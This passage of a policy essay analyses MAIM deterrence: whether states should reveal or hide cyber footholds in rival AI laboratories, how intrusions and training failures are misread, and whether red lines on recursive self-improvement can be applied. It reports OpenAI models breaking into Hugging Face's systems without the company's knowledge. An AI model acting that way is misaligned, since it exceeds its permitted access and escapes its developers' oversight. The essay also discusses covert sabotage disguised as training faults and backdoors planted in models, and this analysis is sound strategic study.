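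*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) suggests two tests for whether a state should reveal a secret capability: how easily the state could replace it, and how easily the adversary could counter it. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the United States revealed that it had been listening to Soviet air defence radio. It had other sources, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications. But the United States kept quiet about CANOPY WING, an alleged programme for disrupting Soviet command systems, because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. *Conceal or Reveal?*, a later article by Green and Long, argues that a long peacetime rivalry gives states more reason to reveal secret capabilities than earlier scholars had thought.

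A single foothold in a training cluster is a poor choice to reveal as proof of access. It may have taken a year or more to establish, and the engineers who would have to remove it are capable and have every reason to hurry. A state with several independent ways in could more easily sacrifice one.

### The implants in Russia's power grid

The best-known disclosure of standing access came in June 2019, when Sanger and Perlroth (2019) reported in the New York Times that the United States had placed computer code inside Russia's power grid. Their sources, current and former American officials, described the intrusions as a warning to President Vladimir Putin. Sullivan (2019), summarising the report for CNN, wrote that the code was also meant to let the United States attack if a significant conflict arose. The same access was therefore meant to serve as both a warning and a weapon, a combination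 Gartzke and Lindsay consider difficult.

It is unclear whether the American government meant to send the warning. GZERO Media (2019) thought the leak was probably intentional and compared the operation to mining a harbour. In *Russia's Power Grid Is an Easy Target for U.S. Hacking*, the columnist Leonid Bershidsky (2019) was also struck by the officials' apparent cooperation, and he thought the real message was that the military could attack Russia without White House approval. President Trump publicly denied the story. According to Security Affairs' *NYT Report*, officials had hesitated to brief him in detail because he might cancel the operation or discuss it with foreigners. Russian analysts therefore had to decide how seriously to take a threat that came from anonymous officials and that the president had denied.

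They also had to guess what the United States wanted. John Bolton, the national security adviser, had said days earlier that anyone engaged in cyber operations against the country would "pay a price" (Waller 2019). The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, objected that a state making a deterrent threat should be able to withdraw it once the other side changes its behaviour. It could not see what change, short of giving up cyber operations altogether, would have led the Americans to remove the code.

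Russian officials played the matter down. TASS reported the Kremlin's reaction under the title *US cyberwar against Russia is hypothetical possibility, says Kremlin spokesman*, and the energy ministry told reporters that the grid had "a high level of protection", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Energy Ministry Says Grid Is Safe, Despite Report on U.S. Cyberattacks* (2019). They might have said the same whether or not they had found anything. CERT-EU, the European Union's cybersecurity team, wrote in *US & Russia mutually targeting their power grids* (2019) that it knew of no disruption linked to the implants. It also mentioned a security company's finding that a Russian group was probing American and Asian grids. That probing had probably begun before the disclosure, so it does not show that the warning failed.

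The public record therefore doesn't show whether the United States lost its access or whether Russia held back because of it. But it shows that officials can disclose access to a system without saying which machines they have entered. This is easier with a national grid than with a laboratory, because a grid is enormous to search and engineers cannot simply switch it off to clean it. A warning about one AI project would narrow the rival's search much more.

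### Advertising the ability and hiding the foothold

Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge for deterrence to hold. They made a similar point in TIME, saying that the United States would have to make its threat against destabilising projects clear. Yet their 2025 paper also recommends covert sabotage that looks like an ordinary disappointing training run. They count the disguise as an advantage because it limits diplomatic fallout. But a laboratory that blames its own engineers for a bad result has learned nothing about its rival's resolve, and will probably fix the supposed bug and start again.

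The two positions are compatible if a state advertises its general ability to sabotage AI projects while hiding each foothold. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's later article in *Article Review 145*, recommends this approach for weapons in general, showing what they can do while concealing the technical details. Green and Long describe how the United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviets learn that the technology worked while feeding them false information about how it worked. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure.

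A government could do something similar with AI sabotage. It might announce that its cyber command trains for attacks on data centres, or let observers watch its hackers ruin a training run in a mock laboratory. This would be more convincing than a bare threat. But stealth aircraft threatened any Soviet radar they flew past, whereas a foothold works against one network. A rival could accept that American hackers are very good and still believe that they have not broken into its own laboratory. It could also respond by tightening security everywhere, which might expose undisclosed footholds.

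Holmes adds that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly because its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. A team with hidden access to a laboratory's network can rehearse on a copy, but it cannot test its attack on the real training run without risking discovery. Its government might therefore be unsure whether the threat would work.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague threat can still deter. Their example is the suggestion by American generals that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. No rival seems eager to test that threshold, and no cyberattack has taken down the American grid. The example shows that a state can leave its red line vague, but it offers less support for deterrence by hidden footholds, because everyone knows that the United States has nuclear weapons. Gartzke and Lindsay similarly argue that vague American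 statements about cyber retaliation are credible because they are backed by military forces that remain effective after they are revealed.

One kind of cyber threat might also work even if disclosed. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden backdoors into American models during training, or claim to have done so. If American engineers could not prove that a model was clean, their government might hesitate to use it for military purposes. Any state can make this claim, though, so its credibility would depend on the state's record of successful intrusions. The threat would also do less to deter a state willing to use a model it did not fully trust.

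### Does the target need to know who did it?

Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not depend on attribution. Cyber deterrence usually means threatening to punish hackers, and a victim who cannot identify them has nobody to punish. Under MAIM, the state making the threat would do the hacking, so it already knows whom to attack.

A project's owner can expect it to fail without knowing who would sabotage it. If two rivals each had an independent 60% chance of stopping the project, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 84%. With three such rivals, it would be about 94%. The real chance would probably rise less with each added rival, because defences that kept out one would often keep out the others. Anonymity might also make the threat easier to believe, because a saboteur that expects to stay hidden has less reason to fear retaliation.

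But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early acts of sabotage to signal that the project has crossed a line. An anonymous attack is a poor signal because the target doesn't know whose line it crossed or whom to negotiate with. The target also needs some assurance that the attacks will stop if it complies. If a Chinese laboratory can't tell whether the United States or Russia ruined its training run, neither government can give that assurance on its own. Anonymous sabotage can make a project less likely to succeed, but it is much less useful for bargaining over whether the project should continue.

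A state could partly solve this by publicly announcing that it will sabotage any intelligence recursion, then never admitting to a particular attack. When a recursion failed, its owners would suspect that state. The warning would have a known source, but the saboteur would lose much of the protection of anonymity.

### Is the loss large enough?

Even a government that believes the threat may decide to race. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, who argue that a state is essentially no worse off if a rival sabotages its AI programme than if it halts the programme itself, because it loses the programme either way. Abecassis similarly argues that a maiming attack would not do enough harm to deter a dedicated rival.

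A little algebra shows how much depends on this. Set the value of complying at 0. Let G be what the racing state gains if it succeeds, p the chance that sabotage stops it, and C the amount by which sabotage leaves it worse off than if it had complied. The expected value of racing is

(1 − p)G − pC.

The threat deters a state that cares only about this expected value when pC > (1 − p)G, which is the same as p > G/(G + C). The table gives the result when success is worth 100.

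| Cost of sabotage beyond compliance (C) | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter (p) |
|---|---|
| 0 | No chance below 1 is enough |
| 10 | More than about 0.91 |
| 50 | More than about 0.67 |
| 100 | More than 0.50 |
| 300 | More than 0.25 |

The top row shows Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's argument that a state has nothing to lose by trying if being sabotaged leaves it no worse off than complying. Even a 1% chance of success is worth 1, compared with 0 for complying. If being sabotaged leaves the state only slightly worse off than complying, sabotage deters it only when sabotage is very reliable.

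Hendrycks and Khoja reply, in effect, that hardening, delay and further escalation make C larger. Their proposal also leaves a complying state with more than Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr assume. It is mainly meant to deter fully autonomous research, so a state could comply and still keep its laboratories, commercial models and AI-assisted research. If a rival disabled the state's data centres, the state would lose some of these too. Quietly corrupting one experimental model would do much less damage, so the attacks that are easiest to hide tend to have the smallest C.

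The threat of escalation could raise C by far more than the sabotage does. A government might accept losing a training run but not losing its data centres to missiles. The missiles are then the deterrent, and they deter only if the target believes the saboteur would use them.

Hardening is more complicated, because the state pays for it whether or not the sabotage succeeds, and it also lowers p. Suppose G is 100, C is 10 and sabotage has an 80% chance of working. Racing is then worth 20 − 8 = 12. If the state spends 20 on defences that cut the chance of sabotage working to 50%, racing is worth 50 − 5 − 20 = 25, so the defences make racing more attractive despite their cost. If the same defences cost 40, racing with them is worth only 5, and the state would do better to race without them. The cost of hardening therefore helps to deter only where protection is expensive relative to what it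 achieves, which Hendrycks and Khoja believe is true today.

The calculation also assumes that a state that complies is safe from its rivals' projects, but a state that halts may be dominated by a rival that keeps racing. Suppose this danger lowers a state's payoff by 30 if it either complies or suffers successful sabotage. Racing successfully is then worth 130 more than complying, and with C at 50 the required p rises from 0.67 to 0.72. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to sabotage American projects would probably also agree to limit its own, which would remove this extra reason to race. Fear of losing control of a superintelligence lowers G and therefore the required p, and a government that thought its own recursion likely to end in disaster would need little deterring.

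### Backups, spare data centres and restarts

In these calculations, p is the chance that sabotage stops the whole project in time, which may be much lower than the chance that it spoils one training run. If an attack crashes the machines, the engineers can reload the last saved copy of the model and lose only the work done since. Covert corruption is harder to undo because the engineers must notice the problem and work out when it began, and the saved copies may be corrupted too. They can still restart from an earlier copy or from the beginning.

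Wildeford and Delaney add that a state can rebuild destroyed data centres or move its training elsewhere. Suppose each attack has an independent 80% chance of success and the laboratory has time for three training attempts. The saboteur's chance of stopping all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. With C at 50, an 80% chance would have been enough to deter the state, but 51% is not. If the first attack reveals the saboteur's foothold, later attacks are less likely to succeed. If they each have a 50% chance, the saboteur's chance of stopping all three attempts falls to 20%.

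But restarts take time, and in a close race a saboteur may only need to cause a delay. If the laboratory could make just one attempt before its rivals caught up, the saboteur's 80% chance would again be enough. Spare data centres shorten the delay, but a state that keeps them idle gives up computing power it could have used in the race.

Governments can influence p by choosing how well to protect their projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring AI-fuelled conflict by making the systems that support AI more resilient, which would tend to lower p. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence might want laboratories to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that cyberattacks still work and rivals have less need for missiles.

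A government deciding whether to race can only use its own estimate of p. Suppose a saboteur has a hidden foothold that gives it a 90% chance of success, while the rival, which has found nothing, puts the chance at 50%. With G at 100 and C at 50, the rival expects to gain 25 by racing, although the true expected value is −35. If the saboteur reveals the foothold, the rival's estimate may rise above the 67% needed to deter it, but only until its engineers remove the intruders. If the saboteur stays silent, the rival goes ahead, and the saboteur must either attack or let the project continue.

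## How could each side misread an intrusion into an AI laboratory?

If a laboratory's engineers discover an intruder who was meant to stay hidden in their network, their government may misjudge whether the intruder was there to spy, steal or prepare an attack. It can't expect an honest answer from the government that sent the intruder. That government, judging from whatever its people can see, may mistake the laboratory's ordinary commercial research for a bid for dominance, or the reverse.

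### What was the intruder there to do?

States can frighten each other without meaning to. A government that feels insecure builds up its forces. Its neighbour sees the forces but not the motive and builds up its own, which seems to confirm the first government's fears. ISSF's *Roundtable 10 6*, a collection of scholarly reviews, traces this idea, known as the security dilemma, to John Herz in the 1950s and Robert Jervis in the 1970s. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when the means of defence look like the means of attack. For example, a neighbour has little reason to fear a fortress, which can't move, but can't easily tell whether a tank division is there to defend or to invade.

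Ben Buchanan, in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), extended the argument to hacking. He argues that because a targeted attack takes a long time to prepare, a government that wants the option only as a precaution must break in well ahead of time. If the target discovers the intrusion, it can't easily tell a contingency plan from the start of an attack. Buchanan adds that states also break into foreign networks for purely defensive reasons. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe one case in which the US National Security Agency got into computers that Chinese hackers used to launch their operations. The agency learned whom the hackers had attacked, whom they might attack next and what tools they used.

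He also points out that an intruder who came only to look can do something worse later. The attackers who erased data at the oil company Aramco, Sony and the Sands casino company needed no more access than a defensive intruder would have had.

An AI laboratory that finds an intruder may be unable to tell whether the aim is spying or sabotage. An intruder who controls an administrator's account on the computers that train a model can read the training logs to follow the project's progress, copy the model's weights, alter the training data to make the model worse, or stop the machines. Until the intruder steals or damages something, the engineers find only signs that someone is watching. The government behind the intrusion may not have decided what it wants. An intruder who can only read the staff's messages can't stop a training run, but spies and saboteurs both have reason to seek an administrator's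 powers, which also make it easier to hide.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little such a discovery may reveal. In its simplest form,

odds after the discovery = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the observed traces if the intruder is preparing sabotage, divided by the probability of finding them if the intruder is only spying. If both purposes leave the same traces, the ratio is 1, and even the most thorough examination of them will not change the analysts' estimate. Analysts who initially see a 10% chance of sabotage will still see a 10% chance afterward. If the two countries are in a crisis and the analysts start at 40%, they will stay at 40%.

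Some traces do favour one explanation. Suppose the foothold reaches the controls of the data centre's cooling system, and this is five times as likely if the intruder is preparing sabotage as if it is not. In calm times, the odds of sabotage rise from 1:9 to 5:9, or about 36%. In the crisis, they rise from 2:3 to 10:3, or about 77%. A government that assumed sabotage whenever it seemed more likely than not would react only in the crisis, although its engineers had found the same evidence both times.

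| How likely the traces are under sabotage, compared with spying | Chance of sabotage, starting from 10% | Chance of sabotage, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as likely | 2% | 12% |
| Equally likely | 10% | 40% |
| Twice as likely | 18% | 57% |
| Five times as likely | 36% | 77% |

The analysts would have to guess the ratio too. A spy might visit the cooling controls because they show how hard the machines are working, which would help the spy estimate the size of a training run. If many spies did so, the ratio might be nearer 2 than 5. A harmless-looking foothold is also less reassuring than the top row implies, because the engineers may have missed another foothold.

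According to Buchanan, how leaders interpret an intrusion is likely to depend on how much they trust the intruding country, how critical the network is and how threatening they consider intrusions in general. All three would push them to assume the worst if a hostile power got into a leading AI laboratory during a race for superintelligence. MAIM would probably push them further, because once a state has advertised its readiness to sabotage, any spy it sends will look more like a saboteur.

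In February 2024 the cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI warned that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese state, had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was positioning itself to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, because its choice of targets and its behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage. China denied involvement. The agencies may well have been right, since a water utility has few secrets worth years of a spy's time. But an AI laboratory could not infer an intruder's purpose from the choice of target, because its secrets are so valuable that spies and thieves would target it as well as saboteurs.

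A government that mistakes a spy for a saboteur may still not react rashly. In an August 2025 AI Frontiers essay on observability, Jason Ross Arnold recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly allowed each other some espionage, although botched spy missions nearly led to dangerous escalation. He thinks it is an open question whether the United States and China would tolerate each other's spying for the sake of MAIM. A defender of MAIM could add that mistaking a spy for a saboteur gives a government more reason to hold back its own project, which is the purpose of threatening sabotage, though the government might instead strike back at the intruder.

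### Training faults and suspected sabotage

The target may also see an attack where there was none, because large training runs go wrong for many ordinary reasons. Chips fail, sometimes producing wrong answers instead of stopping. Faulty data gets in, and settings that worked for a small model can fail for a large one. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the unpredictability of training runs gives attackers cover, but it can also make an ordinary failure look like sabotage.

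David Abecassis of MIRI notes that developers closely track a model's performance during pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns from data. He thinks they could plausibly notice interference well before that stage ended. Their charts would show that something had gone wrong, but not why. To find the cause, the engineers could repeat part of the run from a saved copy on different machines. They would suspect the original hardware if the fault disappeared, and the data or the code if it came back. In the data or the code, a colleague's mistake might look the same as an intruder's deliberate change.

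Suppose 30% of training runs give bad results without any interference, and sabotaged runs always do. If the engineers start with a 1% suspicion that a particular run was sabotaged, a bad result raises it to only about 3%. But if they have just found a foreign intruder in the network, they might start at 20%, and the same result would raise their suspicion to about 45%. They could therefore blame a spy who changed nothing for a failure caused by a faulty chip. The project's leaders might also prefer this explanation, since they would rather blame a foreign government than their own staff for an expensive failure.

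### An intruder with no state behind it

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026) that OpenAI paused some training after discovering the intrusion.

Hugging Face is not a frontier laboratory, and both it and OpenAI are American, which must have made the matter easier to settle. If OpenAI's models had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, investigators there might have traced the attack to an American company and could reasonably have taken it for a state operation. The American government might have replied that no official had ordered it. Even if this was true, a hostile government would have had little reason to believe it. A state that did order an attack could use the same excuse.

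The incident therefore adds to the calculation about spies and saboteurs the possibility that a company's AI models broke in without its knowledge. The skill of an operation is now weaker evidence that a government was involved. Even the company responsible may be unable to help investigators at first, as OpenAI would have been until it found out what its models had done.

### When the intruder misreads the project

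Arnold describes two ways a government can misjudge a rival's AI work. It can miss a breakthrough, for example if its spies overlook a powerful new model design, and the rival then reaches superintelligence unopposed. It can also infer a breakthrough that hasn't happened. In his example, American analysts learn that China is stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when China is only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The United States then sabotages a harmless project and may provoke retaliation.

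He argues that part of the problem is that governments would watch the wrong things. Computing power, chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter just as much. He cites R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost much less to develop than American frontier models and surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. The example only partly supports his argument, because DeepSeek published the model. American officials misjudged how cheaply a Chinese company could produce a strong model, which is a smaller error than missing a secret bid for dominance.

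Even accurate intelligence could arrive too late, because a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before foreign analysts understood what they were seeing.

There are also many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, with several more in allied European countries, and some spread their work over many sites. He thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate because of their close ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance. But leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, which gives American analysts something to study, though a company may keep a better model to itself.

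The last difficulty Arnold raises is that spying can itself cause escalation. A state that gets close enough to measure its rival's progress may also be close enough to steal the rival's methods, and the rival has no reason to assume it won't. The rival will probably tighten its secrecy and may spread false information to make its project look less advanced. Each side then has less information about the other and trusts that information less.

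*An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, a Modern War Institute essay on nuclear deterrence, compares this with the Soviet Union's first nuclear test in 1949. American and British weather aircraft carried paper filters that collected radioactive particles from the explosion. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe that the American monopoly had ended until they saw further intelligence. According to the essay, there would probably be no equivalent of the filters for superintelligence, and either side would be unlikely to know when a cycle of self-improving AI had properly begun. That would make it easier than in 1949 for officials to disbelieve the news or believe the worst, whichever they were inclined to do.

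False alarms can outnumber correct ones even when a government's analysts are good. Suppose they assess 1,000 rival projects, of which 20 are real bids for dominance. If they detect 90% of the real bids and wrongly raise the alarm over 10% of the other projects, they catch 18 bids, miss 2, and raise 98 false alarms. Only 18 of their 116 alarms, or about 16%, are correct.

| Projects that are bids for dominance | Bids detected | Harmless projects that raise an alarm | Chance that an alarm is right |
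|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 2% | 99% | 10% | 17% |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 65% |
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 10% | 4% |

Getting better at spotting real bids would hardly help the government here, and clearing harmless projects quickly would help far more. MAIM's proponents could object to these invented numbers and say that in a serious race, many more than 2% of leading projects would be bids for dominance. If the share were 20%, most alarms would be right. But MAIM is supposed to discourage such bids, so the better it works, the rarer they become. If it cut the share from 2% to 0.5%, about 96% of alarms would be false. As deterrence succeeded, a growing proportion of the analysts' alarms would therefore be mistaken, and the officials reading their reports might not realise it.

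Even a 16% chance could lead some governments to attack if they thought missing a bid would be much worse than sabotaging a project needlessly.

### Does access inside the laboratory help?

A satellite can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it draws, and trade records can suggest how many chips are inside. Neither shows what the chips are being used for. They could be used to answer customers' questions, train next year's commercial model or run an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to find ways of telling destabilising projects from acceptable ones, so that no one attacks a data centre that only runs a consumer service.

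Someone inside the network can see much more, including which programs are running, what the unreleased models can do, and whether people or AIs are choosing the next experiments. That could greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a government acts only when its satellite analysts and its hackers both raise the alarm. If each group has the 90% and 10% rates used above and their errors are unrelated, a joint alarm is right about 62% of the time instead of 16%. However, the government would miss 19% of real bids instead of 10%. The improvement would also be smaller if both groups could make the same mistake, for instance by believing a chief executive's boastful speech.

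An outside review of Anthropic suggests what an observer without inside information could miss. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the review in November 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and its own estimates of their progress, and let it interview staff. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from one jump, but that the unreleased models make this argument untenable. A foreign government without access to the unreleased models could have missed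 the acceleration.

But METR's estimate was still imprecise. Its range, about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, runs from a modest improvement to a transformation. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. If the company's own leaders are unsure, an intruder reading their files will probably be unsure too. An intruder might find details that Anthropic cut from the published report, but couldn't ask a researcher what a chart meant, as METR could.

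The laboratory can also manipulate what a spy learns. If its engineers find an intruder's foothold, they can leave it in place and feed it false documents, so the source a government trusts most may be the one that misleads it most. The Modern War Institute essay predicts that advanced AI will help those hiding information as well as those searching for it, because it can produce convincing fakes in quantity. The intruder's analysts would then have to question whether any memo, alarming or reassuring, was real.

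The access that makes a state less likely to mistake a rival's harmless project for a bid for superintelligence also makes the rival more likely to mistake a spy for a saboteur. As a review of Buchanan's book in Lawfare notes, states in other fields can gather defensive intelligence largely by remote observation, for example with spy satellites, but in cyberspace they have to enter each other's networks. Unlike a satellite, a hacker inside a data centre's cluster might be able to switch off its cooling, and the laboratory's government must allow for that whatever the hacker was sent to do. Limiting footholds to systems that only record the work would reduce this danger, at least if the target found them and believed there were no others.

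### The dispute over red lines

Better information is useful only if the intruder's government knows what to look for, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that it would. AI could advance towards superintelligence in many small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack. They call this the "salami slicing problem", and ask at what point China would refuse an American advance if it had tolerated the one before.

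Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a line, intelligence recursion, and that crossing it would clearly warrant disruption. Hendrycks has also said that rivals could detect a recursion.

Abecassis thinks this line has the same slicing problem. AI's help to its own developers grows gradually, so there may be no particular day when assisted research becomes autonomous. He also thinks the line comes too late. AI that can write software by itself is acceptable under MAIM but may be only a short step from a decisive weapon, such as one that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Rivals would therefore have to watch very closely and react very fast.

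An earlier line would allow more time but would be harder to draw. Training a model to program better also makes it better at AI research, even if the company doesn't intend that. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often add abilities after the main training. Banning dangerous abilities in advance might therefore require a government to ban much of the industry's ordinary progress. Abecassis accepts something close to this. He would prefer to draw the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which other countries can monitor more easily, and he admits that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

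He also finds the proposal circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give a state the leverage to demand inspections. But the state can't make a convincing threat until it knows its rival has crossed the line, and it may not know that without inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja would presumably reply that a state can begin with its own spies, since they expect deterrence to start with each side's unilateral capabilities and mature into a system of verification. That answers the objection if spying works well enough at the start. It also means that the states would have to rely on breaking into each other's laboratories during the most suspicious period, before they had agreed on inspections.

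Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. They think vague nuclear threats have protected the American power grid, and they point out that the law restrains people even though it often uses loose terms such as "reasonable". They consider tax law, which mostly avoids such terms, unusually fragile, presumably because people can find ways around exact rules. They accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example. They think governments should start with a rough line and explain it through continuing talks, with limited sabotage as a signal if the talks fail.

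The legal comparison has some force, since a state that announced an exact threshold would invite its rival to stop just short of it. But courts hear both sides and publish their decisions, so people learn over time what "reasonable" means, and rival governments have no such court. A laboratory that suffered a mild act of sabotage might not recognise the failure as sabotage, and if it did, it would still have to work out which of its activities had provoked it. An ambiguous threshold can make a rival more cautious about approaching it, but it also makes an attack much harder to interpret.

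### Has any company reached the line?

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures that can be used to apply Hendrycks and Khoja's line to a real laboratory. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* (2026) that the company rated its research and development tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

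Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured, so on these figures Anthropic had not crossed the line.

The figures are rough. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) adds that the industry has no standard method for measuring this, and that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Another company doing similar work could count its tasks differently and get a very different percentage. A rival government would also hesitate to trust a company's own account of how autonomous its AIs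 were.

Even if the figures are exactly right, they show how hard the line would be to apply. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. If a recursion is thought of as thousands of AIs working on the next generation, most of that description was already true. The agents lacked full autonomy because people still set the tasks and supervised the results. Satellite images and chip counts would not reveal whether those people were making real decisions or approving whatever the AIs proposed. A laboratory could keep one person in the loop for each project and formally remain at AL4.

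The definition also leaves open how much of the work must be autonomous. Few people would call it a recursion if next year's index put 5% of Anthropic's research at AL5, all of it in routine testing. Most probably would at 95%, even if people still chose the research goals, although the company could deny it by reading "fully autonomous" strictly. A rival would have to choose a threshold between these figures, and two rivals might choose differently. Anthropic's share of AI-led work rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, so the period of disagreement might be short, but that would also leave less time to settle it.

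METR's review led to a dispute of this kind over the threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress in Anthropic's own safety policy. According to Mowshowitz, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra read her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy. Anthropic had written the threshold and invited the reviewers in, yet it was still not obvious whether the company had crossed it. A foreign intelligence service would have worse evidence and less reason to interpret it charitably.

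Recursion is still a better red line than "AGI". It is something people do in a laboratory, so a well-placed observer could in principle check for it. In September 2026 it was also fairly clear whether Anthropic had crossed that line, if the company reported its figures honestly. The line would become harder to apply as the human role shrank, which is when the rivals would most need it to be clear.

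### Is poor visibility a problem with MAIM or with the race?

Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of Arnold's account of how states might misjudge one another, and they agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the chance of conflict. But they reply, as they do to other warnings of escalation, that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, with or without MAIM.

This is a fair answer to the claim that MAIM creates the uncertainty, since analysts would raise the 98 false alarms in the example above whether or not their government had a policy of sabotage. But the policy could change how many of those alarms lead to an attack. If a government has no way into the laboratory, officials who receive a doubtful report can spy further, protest or consider a missile strike, which most will be reluctant to order. If it already has access to the network and an attack ready, they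 have an easier and quieter option. If officials would act on 1 alarm in 50 without a prepared attack and 1 in 10 with one, the 98 false alarms would lead to about 10 needless attacks instead of 2.

The talks and inspections proposed as part of MAIM, however, might reduce the number of false alarms or persuade governments not to race. If a government with a prepared attack acts on 1 in 10 false alarms, as before, the false alarms would have to fall from 98 to about 20 to bring the needless attacks back down to 2. Agreed inspections might achieve that. Spying alone might too, if it identified harmless projects well enough, but it would give the other side more intruders to find and misread.

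## Does access that can be lost create pressure to strike first?

A government with a cyberattack ready may use it in response to a doubtful report, both because attacking is easy and because it might soon lose the option. The laboratory could discover the intrusion in an audit, accidentally cut off access in a routine software update, or move its best models to an isolated network. Critics of MAIM warn that governments under this pressure would sabotage projects they did not yet understand. Critics often conflate preemption, prevention and use-it-or-lose-it pressure, which arise from different fears and call for different remedies.

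### Fear of the rival and fear for the foothold

Preemption comes from the fear that the other side is about to attack. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, an armed householder meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same. In an AI race, the United States might sabotage Chinese laboratories because it expected Chinese hackers to sabotage American ones within days.

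Striking first protects a country only if it stops the rival from striking back, and sabotaging an AI laboratory would not do that. China's government hackers do not work out of its AI laboratories, and their footholds in American networks would survive the loss of a Chinese training run. Suppose Washington sees a 30% chance that China will sabotage an American project. Striking first might raise that chance to 80%, because China might retaliate. The attack would also alert Chinese engineers, who might then find other American footholds. Preemption is therefore a weak motive for this kind of sabotage, unless the rival's hackers depend on AI models that run in the targeted data centre. That may become more common as AI takes over more of the work of hacking.

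A state may strike preventively because it fears being weaker later. The political scientist James Fearon analysed this motive in a 1995 article on why states fight wars that leave both of them worse off. Suppose a rising state and a declining state dispute something worth 100, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each. Today each has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to the declining state. In five years its chance of winning will be 10%, war will be worth 10 − 20 = −10, and it will have to accept almost any terms. The rising state could promise it 40, which is more than it would get by fighting now, but would have little reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Unless the rising state can hand over enough today, the declining state does better to fight now.

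Sabotage under MAIM would mostly be prevention, which the MAIM paper and some other writing on AI call preemption. In Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage describes a "preemptive war" that a state starts to keep another from achieving AI it sees as an intolerable future threat. He fears that the perceived need to strike first could become overwhelming even when information is incomplete. He thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, whereas governments had years during the Cold War to work out ideas such as mutual assured destruction. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* uses the more exact term, "preventive", and offers a framework of variables that shape the pressure to attack.

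Use-it-or-lose-it pressure comes from the risk that a saboteur will lose its means of attack. A government that fears a rival's rise can still wait for better evidence if its missiles will reach the data centre next year as easily as today. Waiting is riskier if all it has is cyber access that the laboratory might remove next week. The pressure makes a government that is already worried act sooner and on weaker evidence, but it gives no government a reason to attack a project it considers harmless.

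### Strike now or wait?

A simple model shows how much sooner. A state has access to a rival's laboratory and must either sabotage the project now or wait one period, after which it will know for certain whether the project is a bid for dominance. Let

- q be the chance that the project is a bid;
- s the chance that sabotage works;
- h the chance that the state loses its access by waiting;
- D the harm it suffers from a successful bid;
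- K the cost of striking, including any retaliation.

If the state strikes now, it pays K for certain and still suffers D if the project is a bid and the sabotage fails. Its expected loss is

K + q(1 − s)D.

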